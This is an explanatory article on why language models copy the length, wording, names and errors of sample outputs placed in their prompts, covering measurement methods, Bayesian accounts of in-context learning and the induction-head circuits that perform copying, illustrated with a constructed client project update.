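# How language models copy the sample outputs they are given

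## Sample outputs and what counts as copying them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People often paste a finished document into one and ask for another like it. The model may copy more than they intended, such as the document's length, its phrases or a mistake in its figures.

### Tokens, prompts and examples

A model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, one token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 180-word document is about 240 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into pieces. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), the first name "Chuck" is a single token and the surname "Mangione" is two, "Mang" and "ione". To repeat an unusual name, a model therefore has to produce several tokens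 in the right order.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The text the user supplies at the start is called the prompt. An instruction, a page of notes and an old document all reach the model as tokens in this same text, and any of them can affect any word of the answer.

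Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights learned in training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested the model with no examples ("zero-shot"), with one ("one-shot") and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). They argued for examples partly because a request alone can leave the form of the output unclear. For instance, a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres doesn't specify the table's format or contents, which are hard to convey without an example.

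A sample output is a finished piece of work, in the prompt or in the model's working files, that shows what the result could look like. Few-shot examples normally pair a question with its answer, but a sample output often comes without the request that led to it. The prompt then doesn't show which features of the sample were requested and which were the writer's habits.

AI companies recommend examples and warn about them in the same guides. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, written for users of its Claude models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It also advises varying them so that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* gives a similar warning and adds that too many examples can make a model fit its answers too closely to them.

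### A constructed example

The project update below is a made-up 180-word message from a small web agency to its client, a dental practice.

> Project update: Harlow Dental, week 6
>
> Hello Ruth,
>
> Here is where the website stands at the end of week six. The new booking page is on track for launch. Patients can now choose a dentist, pick a time and receive a confirmation by text message.
>
> - Design, 12 hours: we finished the home page and the page for new patients, using the photographs you sent on Monday.
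> - Development, 19 hours: we connected the booking form to your appointment calendar and fixed the fault that showed closed days as free.
> - Testing, 14 hours: we tried the site on six phones and three tablets, and found two small layout problems, both now corrected.
>
> That brings the total for the week to 46 hours, which is within the budget we agreed in March.
>
> Next week we will load the four remaining staff biographies and train your reception team to change opening times. To keep to the plan, we need the biographies from you by Thursday. Please call me if you would like to see the new booking page before then.
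>
> Kind regards, Tom Ashby

The hours add up to 45, and the update gives 46.

Tom now pastes this text into a prompt and asks for an update to another client, Calder Freight. Calder wants a page where customers can track deliveries. Work has stopped until the firm chooses between two suppliers of map data. A good update would be short, open with that choice and compare the two suppliers side by side. It would not need a breakdown of hours.

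| What the model might reuse | In the Harlow Dental sample | In the Calder Freight update |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted form | Plain words, a greeting, a request with a deadline | The same tone, and a date for Calder's decision |
| Unwanted form | 180 words, three bullets, hours by type of work | Three bullets and a list of hours around a single decision |
| Unwanted content | The client's name, the booking page, the claim that launch is on track | "Harlow Dental" in the heading, or a launch "on track" when work has stopped |
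| Error | 12 + 19 + 14 given as 46 | 46 hours again, or new figures with a total that is one too high |

Whether a feature shared with the sample counts as wanted form or as copying depends on the task. If Calder's week had looked like Harlow's, the three bullets would count as wanted form. Some prompts specify what the model may take from the examples. The one printed in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) tells the model to use the examples only for style and grammar, and not to reuse their main entities, events or content.

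Surface copying means repeating a sample's wording, names, length or layout where the task did not call for it, as with the wrong client name and the three bullets. Content anchoring means staying close to a sample's ideas, approach or errors even when the wording is new. The Calder update would be an example of content anchoring if it used entirely new sentences but reported the week under design, development and testing only because the sample did.

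A model's output can resemble its prompt in wording but not in content, or in content but not in wording. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine models that wrote controllers' radio messages with and without the full transcript of another flight as a worked example. With the example, eight of the nine produced wording closer to that of real controllers, though the gain was small. A judge's overall rating improved for only five, a result that chance could easily explain. The models picked up the form but were not measurably better at choosing the right instruction. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept mostly left out its words but still wrote text closer to it in meaning than when the prompt did not contain the concept. *Generative KI für TA* (2025), a German-language paper, says users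 tend to expect the example to supply the form and the model to supply the content. It adds that content from the prompt also passes into the answer, whether right or wrong, especially with longer prompts.

### Why resemblance does not prove copying

Suppose the model's Calder update has three bullets and ends with "Kind regards". The model might have written both without being given the sample. Training rewards a model for predicting frequent continuations, and *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that the model's writing therefore leans towards conventional wording. Two conventional texts will overlap even if neither was copied from the other.

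A long run of matching words is not always evidence of copying. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) reports a search for overlap between generated programming exercises and HumanEval, a set of test problems for code-writing models. Four HumanEval problems shared a run of 13 words with at least one exercise. On inspection, all four matches were false alarms.

The opposite mistake is to take copying for skill. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models available in January 2026 to write product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers. In each prompt, they included three of a reviewer's own reviews and asked for a new one in a different product category. On an automatic measure of style, 32.5% of the reviews from Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed as the work of the same author, compared with 2.5% or less for every other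 model. But under the simpler of the study's two prompts, Gemini's reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. Two sets of genuine reviews by the same people had only 58 exact matches between them, even though that comparison covered more text. Claude Opus's reviews had 11 matches with the samples and GPT 5.2's had 2, so models differ in how much they copy.

Some of Gemini's matches are also too odd to be coincidence. One sentence begins "WHY hadn't I thought of that brand before -- like, maybe" and matches the reviewer's sentence until near the end. However, the human baseline measures how much people repeat themselves, not what Gemini would have written about the same products without reviews in the prompt.

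### Removing the sample and swapping it

The most direct way to find that out is to run the same request on the same model without the sample. The outputs from those runs are the no-sample baseline. Because the choice of tokens involves chance, comparing one output from each condition provides little evidence. Suppose 18 of 20 Calder updates have three bullets when the sample is in the prompt, and 11 of 20 do when it is not. The sample has then raised the share from 55% to 90%, an effect of 35 percentage points. If the name "Harlow Dental" appears only in the sample and nowhere else in the prompt, a single occurrence in the Calder update is strong evidence of copying.

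OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends much the same procedure to developers, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests.

The comparison also works for meaning. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) uses pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt asks for a person's favourite food, and the other asks the same question after mentioning that he likes koalas. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the answer written after the mention is closer in meaning to the mentioned concept, here "koalas". *Guilt by Association* (2026) counts a tie as half, which puts chance at 50%. If the answer written after the mention is closer in 120 of 200 pairs and 20 pairs tie, the rate is (120 + 10) / 200, or 65%.

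Removing the sample also removes information that the user meant to give. Without the Harlow update, the model has no information about the agency's tone, so part of the difference between the two sets of outputs comes from the model using the sample as intended. Swapping the sample for one that differs in a single feature avoids this problem. If a five-bullet version of the Harlow update leads to five-bullet updates for Calder, the number of bullets came from the sample. If correcting 46 to 45 makes the wrong totals disappear, the error came from the sample too. A swap alone cannot show whether either version is better than no sample, since both may push the output in the same direction.

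Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) make both comparisons in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They study coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code in a project's files through tools. They give the agent the same programming task with secure related code in the files, with insecure related code, and, for some tasks, with no related code. The instructions and security tests stay the same, so the researchers can attribute differences in the new code's security to the code around it.

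A test can also be designed so that copying an example gives the wrong answer. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses invented languages in which each word has a stem and two endings, each marking a feature such as size or number. The model has to score a combination that no example shows. In one item the right answer is "glev-ek-dor", while "glev-ek-lu" repeats the second ending of the closest example. If the model scores "glev-ek-lu" higher, that is evidence of copying that a correct answer to an easier question could not provide.

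### Measuring overlap and variety

Most measures of surface copying count shared word sequences. The sample includes the sentence "The new booking page is on track for launch." Suppose the Calder update includes "The new tracking page is on track for launch." Each sentence contains seven runs of three consecutive words, and four of those runs appear in both. The Jaccard score is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs in the pair, which here is 4 / (7 + 7 − 4) = 0.40.

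Other formulas give different scores for the same example. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) surveys how AI developers look for test questions in their training data. The simplest score in use records only whether the two texts share any run, and these do. A second divides the number of shared runs by the number of runs in one text, which gives 4/7, or 0.57, and the paper calls this Jaccard overlap too. A third measures the fraction of the text that the shared runs cover, which is six words of nine, or 0.67, if each word is one token. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same formula and run length.

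Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The two sentences are 1 edit apart in words and 4 apart in characters, because "booking" becomes "tracking" through three substitutions and one insertion. Dividing 4 by the longer sentence's 44 characters gives 0.09, or a similarity of 91%. The sentence "Your page will go live as planned" would score as very different from the sample, although it makes the same false claim about Calder's project. Detecting content anchoring therefore requires measures of meaning, or a check for one particular idea or error.

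The length ratio is the output's length divided by the sample's. With a sample of 180 words, an update of 171 words has a ratio of 171 / 180 = 0.95. If the model's updates average 90 words without the sample, the baseline ratio is 0.50, and adding the sample has moved the length most of the way from 90 words to 180.

Other measures assess variety across many outputs, because fifty updates may each be acceptable and still be tediously alike. Suppose three updates all open with "A quick update on your project". That opening contains four three-word runs, so the three openings have 12 runs in total but only four distinct ones, a share of 4/12 or 0.33. Three openings with no repeated three-word runs would score 1. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares scores of this kind. Self-BLEU averages the word overlap between each output and the others, and self-repetition counts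 four-word runs that recur in other outputs. The compression ratio is the combined size of the outputs divided by their size after file compression. If 9,000 bytes shrink to 3,000, the ratio is 3.0, and a higher ratio means more repetition. *SPA* (2026) uses the opposite reading, in which a lower compression ratio means more repetition.

Length distorts many of these scores. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, had a ratio of 2.37. The longer texts looked more repetitive, even though both sets came from the same articles. *SPA* dealt with this by discarding texts under 100 words and cutting the rest to exactly 100. Samples often change the length of what a model writes, so if scores aren't adjusted for length, an apparent loss of variety may be partly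 due to a change in length.

### Kinds of evidence

Some researchers measure probabilities directly. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that a model gives a higher logit to a token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The paper's term for this is contextual entrainment. Such measurements can detect an effect too weak to change any word of the output, so they cannot show how often finished documents contain copied material. Other researchers look for the parts of the model responsible for copying, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Ablation, which means switching off a component and seeing which behaviour changes, provides evidence about causes inside the particular model studied.

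Experiments with altered examples show which features of an example a model uses. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance barely fell across 12 models. The format of the examples, the range of possible labels and the kind of text mattered more. Their tasks were classification and multiple choice, which are very different from writing a project update. Studies of whole documents and of code are closer to ordinary use. They can measure the copying, for the models and tasks they cover, by removing the sample or swapping it for another and comparing the outputs. Coding agents may also find a sample among the files without being given one.

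Users' reports are the weakest evidence on how common copying is, because they don't count the outputs in which nothing went wrong. They do show which kinds of copying people notice. For example, the newsletter article *Examples Beat Instructions* warns that Claude may echo names, numbers and opinions from an example, and suggests using obvious placeholders such as "Acme Corp".

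## Why predicting text leads a model to repeat its examples

In the main stage of its training, a language model predicts each next token in existing text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty. Texts repeat themselves, so a model predicts them better if it gives repetition a higher probability, even though the objective does not directly reward copying.

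### How often words come back

In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church (2000) measured this repetition in Associated Press news stories by splitting each story in half. In 1990, about 1.5% of all stories had the word "hostages" in the second half. Among the 1,143 stories that had it in the first half, 638 (56%) had it again in the second.

If mentions were independent, a word that appears in a story with probability p would appear twice with a probability of about p². The name "Noriega" had a p of about 0.006, so the probability of two mentions would have been about 0.00004. Church estimated the actual probability at about 0.75p, or 0.0045, which is more than 100 times higher.

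A word's overall frequency had almost no effect on its chance of recurring, and its content mattered much more. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in 1990, but among stories that contained the word in the first half, "Kennedy" recurred in the second half of 27% and "except" in only 5%. Distinctive surnames recurred more often than ordinary first names (71% for "Noriega" and 18% for "John"). By this pattern, "Harlow" is more likely than "Ruth" to recur later in a text.

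A model lowers its training penalty by learning such patterns. Suppose it must estimate the chance that "hostages" will appear in the second half of a story whose first half contains the word. If it always uses the overall rate of 1.5%, its average penalty is 2.36. If it uses 56%, the rate for such stories, the average falls to 0.69.

### From repeated words to repeated patterns

This kind of clustering also seems to help produce in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could take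 the label from the sequence. It could also memorise the label, because labels stayed the same throughout training.

The researchers then tested the models on new characters with random labels, so the models could find the answer only in the sequence. Models trained on more bursty sequences did better, as long as the training data also included many rare characters. Natural language has both properties, but these experiments used images.

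In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched real text for pairs of phrases that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find them, they trained a model briefly on earlier phrases and checked whether it then predicted a later one better. They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Accuracy at in-context learning fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of tokens at random places.

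The drop remained when Chen and colleagues left out exact repetitions. Models therefore learn from ordinary text to reuse patterns as well as words. The test tasks were short, such as changing a verb's tense, so the drop may be a different size for whole documents.

### Inferring the process behind a prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) offer a more general theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that a hidden "concept" shapes each document in the training data, the way the conventions of a biography lead from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can then do the same with the examples in a prompt. For instance, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was"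 is "Polish".

For a list of possible concepts, the theory gives this formula:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The model averages the predictions under each concept, weighting each by the concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. If each example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one's by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

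Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the model's prediction becomes the best available one. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that the prompt's concept is one it has learned. Prompts also string unrelated examples together in a way that ordinary documents don't, and the concepts must differ enough to outweigh this mismatch. Longer examples reduce the error too, so a full document can be strong evidence about the process that produced it.

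None of this requires the model to calculate with Bayes' rule as it writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that training builds the computationally intensive procedure into the weights once and the model reuses it on each prompt.

On this account, copying can be a correct prediction and still be a bad answer. If every update from Tom's agency has three bullets, the best guess is that the next one will too. But Tom asked the model for an update that suits Calder Freight, and that may not take three bullets.

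### How quickly a coincidence becomes a rule

A calculation shows how samples come to look like requirements. Suppose the length of an update can fall into any of ten equally likely bands, and there is a 10% prior chance that the requester wants every update in the same band, which could be any of the ten. Otherwise, the lengths are independent of each other.

A single sample falls in its band with probability 1/10 under either hypothesis, so it leaves the 10% unchanged. Two samples fall in the same given band with probability 1/10 if the length is fixed, but 1/100 if it is free. The chance of a fixed length is then

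(0.10 × 1/10) / (0.10 × 1/10 + 0.90 × 1/100) = 0.010 / 0.019 = 53%.

With three samples in the band, the second term in the denominator shrinks to 0.90 × 1/1,000, and the result is 92%.

| Samples, all in one band | Chance that the length is fixed | Chance that the next update falls in that band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 3 | 92% | 93% |

The last column is the chance that the length is fixed plus one-tenth of the chance that it is free, since a free length can also land in the band. Even one sample nearly doubles the probability of its own length, from 10% to 19%, although it provides no evidence that length matters.

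Counting matches shows why the figure jumps from 10% to 53%. If an update has 20 features, each with ten equally likely values and a 10% chance of being fixed, then on average two features are fixed and match in every sample. Two samples will also agree by chance on about 1.8 of the 18 free features, so 2 of every 3.8 matches, or 53%, reflect a rule. With a third sample, the average number of chance matches across all three falls to 0.18, and 92% of the matches reflect a rule.

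Real models seem to need more examples than this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave up to 128 examples of a persona's answers to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The evidence in these models grew more slowly than the number of examples, whereas in a simple Bayesian calculation each further example would add the same amount.

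### What samples leave open

Any feature of the Harlow update could be a requirement, and a model given only this update has to rely on what it learned in training about which features usually matter. A better model cannot remove this uncertainty. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error of in-context learning into the gap between the model and the best possible predictor, and uncertainty about the task itself. The second part does not depend on the model and shrinks only as the prompt supplies more information.

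Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested what models do when examples fit two rules equally well. In one case, the 16 examples were positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The GPT-3 models mostly labelled new, positive restaurant reviews by sentiment. The examples didn't favour either rule, so this choice came from the models' existing biases.

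More samples help only if they vary in the features that don't matter. Tom might paste in three updates, all with three bullets because he always writes that way. A requirement would produce the same match as a habit, so adding more of Tom's updates wouldn't help distinguish the two. In the length-band example, if a requirement and a habit each start with a probability of 10%, three samples in the same band raise each to 48% and leave free variation at 4%.

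Under these assumptions, a sample of a different length would rule out both a fixed length requirement and a habit of writing to a fixed length. This is a theoretical reason for Anthropic's advice to vary examples. A single sample can also contain several examples of a smaller pattern. Each of the three Harlow bullets names a type of work, gives the hours and describes the result, so that pattern appears three times in one sample.

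### When an instruction should outweigh the samples

A model trained only to predict text treats an instruction as one more passage in a document. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses, makes the request a better guide to what comes next. Si and colleagues compared an early GPT-3 model with an instruction-tuned version. They told each model to label text by a feature other than the task's usual one, such as a review's length instead of its sentiment. The instruction lowered the early model's use of that feature by 2.4 percentage points and raised the tuned model's by 24.2. The tuned model still followed the feature in only about 55% of test cases. The two models also differed in their original training data, so tuning may not account for the whole gap.

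*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of an instruction as the number of examples that would reduce error by the same amount. That value depends on how specific the instruction is and how likely it is to concern the right task.

In the simplest case, the task is to estimate an average. The best estimate is (c × m + n × ȳ) / (c + n), where m is the average stated in the instruction, ȳ is the average of n samples and c is the number of samples the instruction is worth. Suppose individual lengths vary with a standard deviation of 60 words, and three samples average 180 words. If the instruction is to aim for 90 words, and it leaves uncertainty about the average with a standard deviation of 10 words, c is (60/10)², or 36, and the best estimate is 97 words. If the instruction is vague and that standard deviation is 60 words, c is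 1 and the best estimate is 158 words.

An instruction counts for much less when there is doubt about it. A statement with a c of 36 was worth about 35 examples when it was certain to be relevant, but only 5 when it had a 10% chance of being wrong. Old instructions for another client deserve less weight for the same reason. On this account, a written instruction should outweigh the samples when it is precise, it is clearly about the present task, and there are only a few samples.

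Whether models strike this balance depends partly on reasoning, the intermediate working that many current models write before they answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave six models lists of numbers and a statement of this kind. Without reasoning, each of the five models they could test in that mode benefited less than a third as much from the precise statement as an ideal predictor would. With reasoning, four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, came close to the ideal predictor's accuracy. The prompts stated all the uncertainties as numbers, which a request for a project update would not do.

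A single later sentence can also override an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". The instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word in a suitable sentence from 0% to 59%. Adding an ordinary sentence between the instruction and the test sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", reversed the model's preference, although the added sentence had little effect without the instruction. The study covers only one mid-sized model answering without reasoning, but it shows that text can counteract an explicit rule even when nobody presented it as an example.

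### How well the theory fits

The Bayesian account is best at explaining regularities. It predicts that the effect of matching examples will be small at first, grow rapidly, and then level off as the model approaches certainty. Bigelow and colleagues found this S-shaped curve. After they allowed for the slower growth of evidence, their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' behaviour in conditions they had held back. The account also helps explain why random labels did little harm in the experiments by Min and colleagues, since a model can identify a task from the format and the kind of text without the labels.

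Language models do not behave exactly like Bayesian predictors. Examples that a model generates itself contain no new information about the task, so a Bayesian predictor's expectations should not drift on average as these examples are added. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that models passed this test over short runs but drifted over longer ones. The order of independent examples also affects models' predictions, which it would not do for a Bayesian predictor. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that models' predictions can still stay close to the Bayesian answer.

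In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state their beliefs as probabilities. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but came much closer to following it when they could reason and run code. This is weaker evidence about copying, because copying depends on the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, not on the beliefs it states.

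Contextual entrainment, the boost that even random tokens get from appearing in the prompt, is harder to explain. A random word provides no information about Calder's project, so a predictor that had correctly identified the task should not favour it. Church's figures partly explain the effect. In human writing, a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and a model may have learned this too broadly. But if "a text in which earlier words return" counts as one of the hidden concepts, the theory can explain almost any copying after the fact, and it still would not predict the size of the effect. A component that promotes earlier tokens regardless of their relevance would explain the result more directly.

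## How induction heads copy text word for word

Training on repetitive text rewards copying, and researchers have traced in detail one mechanism that models use to do it. When a phrase appears again, a pair of attention heads continues it the way it continued earlier in the text.

### What an attention head does

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token in the text so far. At first, the vector represents little more than the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with attention heads and a feed-forward network that add their results to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into logits for the next token.

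The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention heads can move information from one position to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each head as two separate parts. The query-key part determines which earlier positions the head reads from, and the output-value part determines what the head adds at the current position.

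To do this, the head calculates a query for the current position i, and a key and a value for every position j up to and including i. It then combines them in three steps:

- score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d
- weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (the sum of e^score(i, k) over all positions k up to i)
- result added at i = the sum of weight(i, j) × value(j) over all positions j

Here d is the length of the query, often 64 or 128 numbers. The weights add up to 1. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Suppose there are 240 positions, about the length of the Harlow update. If one position has a score of 8 and the rest have 0, that position gets 93% of the weight. With a score of 4, it would get 19%.

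A head copies when its output-value part raises the logit of the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads did this in a model with one layer and no feed-forward network. But these heads copied crudely, because they could only compare the current token with single earlier tokens. Such a head can raise the logit of "Dental" after words that "Dental" often follows in general, but it has no information about which word came before "Dental" in this prompt.

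### The two-step circuit

Induction heads rely on a head in an earlier layer to copy text. This "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one just before it and stores a record of the earlier token at the later position. The induction head builds its keys from these records and its query from the current token, so its scores are highest at positions whose predecessor matches the current token. Its output-value part then raises the logit of the token at those positions. For example, if the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, the circuit raises the logit of B.

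Suppose a model splits the start of the Harlow heading into six tokens. The previous-token head leaves these records:

| Position | Token | Record of the token before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Project | none |
| 2 | update | Project |
| 3 | : | update |
| 4 | Har | : |
| 5 | low | Har |
| 6 | Dental | low |

Tom now asks for next week's update to the same client, and the model has just written "Har". The induction head's query represents "Har", which matches the record at position 5. The head attends to that position, and its output-value part raises the logit of "low". Once the model has written "low", the query matches the record at position 6, and the head raises the logit of "Dental". The circuit then promotes the next tokens in the sample, a comma, "week" and "6", so the model may copy the out-of-date week number along with the correct client name.

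The induction head changes a token's odds but does not alone determine which token the model outputs. Adding 3 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 20, which would raise a probability of 1% to 17%. Other components add to the same logits, and some may raise the logit of a different token.

The circuit compares tokens within the prompt, so it works on names that never appeared in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the prompt.

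*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a second version of the circuit in GPT-2. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

The circuit also forms in models trained without any text. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of random vectors to find the one vector that correlated with the last vector, and to output the vector after it. Previous-token heads always formed in an earlier layer than induction heads, and both appeared as the error fell sharply. The researchers then froze the attention layers and retrained only the model's input and output stages on handwritten characters. The model quickly learned the new task, which suggests that the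 copying rule did not depend on the kind of data.

### How researchers identify induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

The prefix-matching score measures the attention part. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a version, called the induction score, for a sequence of N tokens that appears twice:

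score = the sum of a(i, i − N + 1) for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1, divided by N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5. The second A is at position 6, and the head should attend to position 2, which holds the first B. If the weights for the second A, B, C and D are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the head scores 0.8.

Few heads score this high. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

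A high score shows only where a head attends, which is half of the definition of an induction head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that strengthen induction heads. A probe that used only the attention pattern was worse at finding these examples than a probe of the whole head.

### How a wanted layout can bring back an unwanted name

Because of this circuit, reusing a sample's layout can lead a model to copy the sample's details too. Suppose Tom's agency starts every update with "Client:" followed by the client's name, and he wants the Calder update to do the same. When the model writes "Client:", it repeats the text that came just before "Harlow Dental" in the sample, so an induction head will promote "Har", the start of the wrong client's name.

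This is an inference from how the circuit works, and the size of the effect would depend on the rest of the prompt. Tom's request contains the name "Calder Freight", and other heads can make the model more likely to write it. The outcome is probably least certain when the model writes the first token of the name. Once the model has written "Har", the tokens "low" and "Dental" each have a clear match in the sample.

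What a head copies also depends on how much text it matches. In the Harlow update, "Harlow" follows the colon in the heading, and "we" follows the three colons in the bullets. A head that matched only the colon would divide its attention among all four positions and mostly promote "we". A head that matched "Project update:" would attend only to the start of "Harlow". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reports that models contain both kinds, which helps explain why they have so many seemingly redundant induction heads.

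Olsson and colleagues observed the same kind of mistake in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then "Mrs Potter" appears. As induction heads formed during training, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" because it now expected "Dursley" again. It also got better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that does recur.

Crosbie and Shutova found that attention heads treat labels in a similar way. They gave Llama-3-8B pairs of words, each followed by a colon and a label, and left the last label blank. The head with the highest prefix-matching score attended from the final colon mainly to the earlier labels, especially the correct one. The pattern was clearest in later layers but did not appear in every head. Attending to what came after earlier colons was useful in this task, but in a client field it would retrieve the wrong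 client.

### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, besides copying phrases, produce most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as how much a model's prediction penalty fell between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This measure is related to accuracy on a task with a few examples but differs from it. They studied 34 transformers throughout training and gave six lines of evidence for their proposal.

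| Line of evidence | Main finding | Support it gives for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads form just as in-context learning improves sharply | Correlational |
| Changed architecture | Making induction easier to build makes the improvement come earlier | Weak, from an intervention |
| Ablation | Removing induction heads greatly reduces in-context learning in small models | None, because they did not ablate their full-scale models |
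| Other abilities | Some heads that copy random text also translate or match categories | Plausible, from a few examples |
| Mechanism | The weights of a small model show how the circuit works | Moderate for some role, none for a main one |
| Continuity | Small and large models go through similar changes in training | By analogy |

The causal evidence comes from small models. In small models with attention heads but no feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward networks, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main cause, because the learning could also come from attention heads and feed-forward networks working together.

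The researchers tested the two-step explanation directly by changing the architecture. A one-layer model cannot normally form induction heads, because it has no earlier layer to record the previous token. The researchers let each key combine the keys for the current and previous tokens, in learned proportions. One-layer models then showed the sharp improvement they had lacked, and deeper models showed it sooner.

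For large models, the main evidence is the timing. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before the rise, the penalty fell by less than 0.15 between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context; afterward, it fell by about 0.4. A fall of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at the 500th token as at the 50th.

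Induction heads formed during the same part of training, but as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, other circuits that need two layers might have formed then too. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so the two changes could look closer together than they were.

Examples from a model with 13 billion parameters show that the matching need not be exact. One head copied repeated sentences. Another attended from each word of a translation to the word in the original to be translated next. A third worked on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number stands for a combination of categories, in this case a month and a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. All three heads also copied random sequences, so the same head can do both literal copying and looser matching.

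### Removing heads from larger models

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2023), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They ranked the heads by importance on 14 language tasks and removed the least important first. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads.

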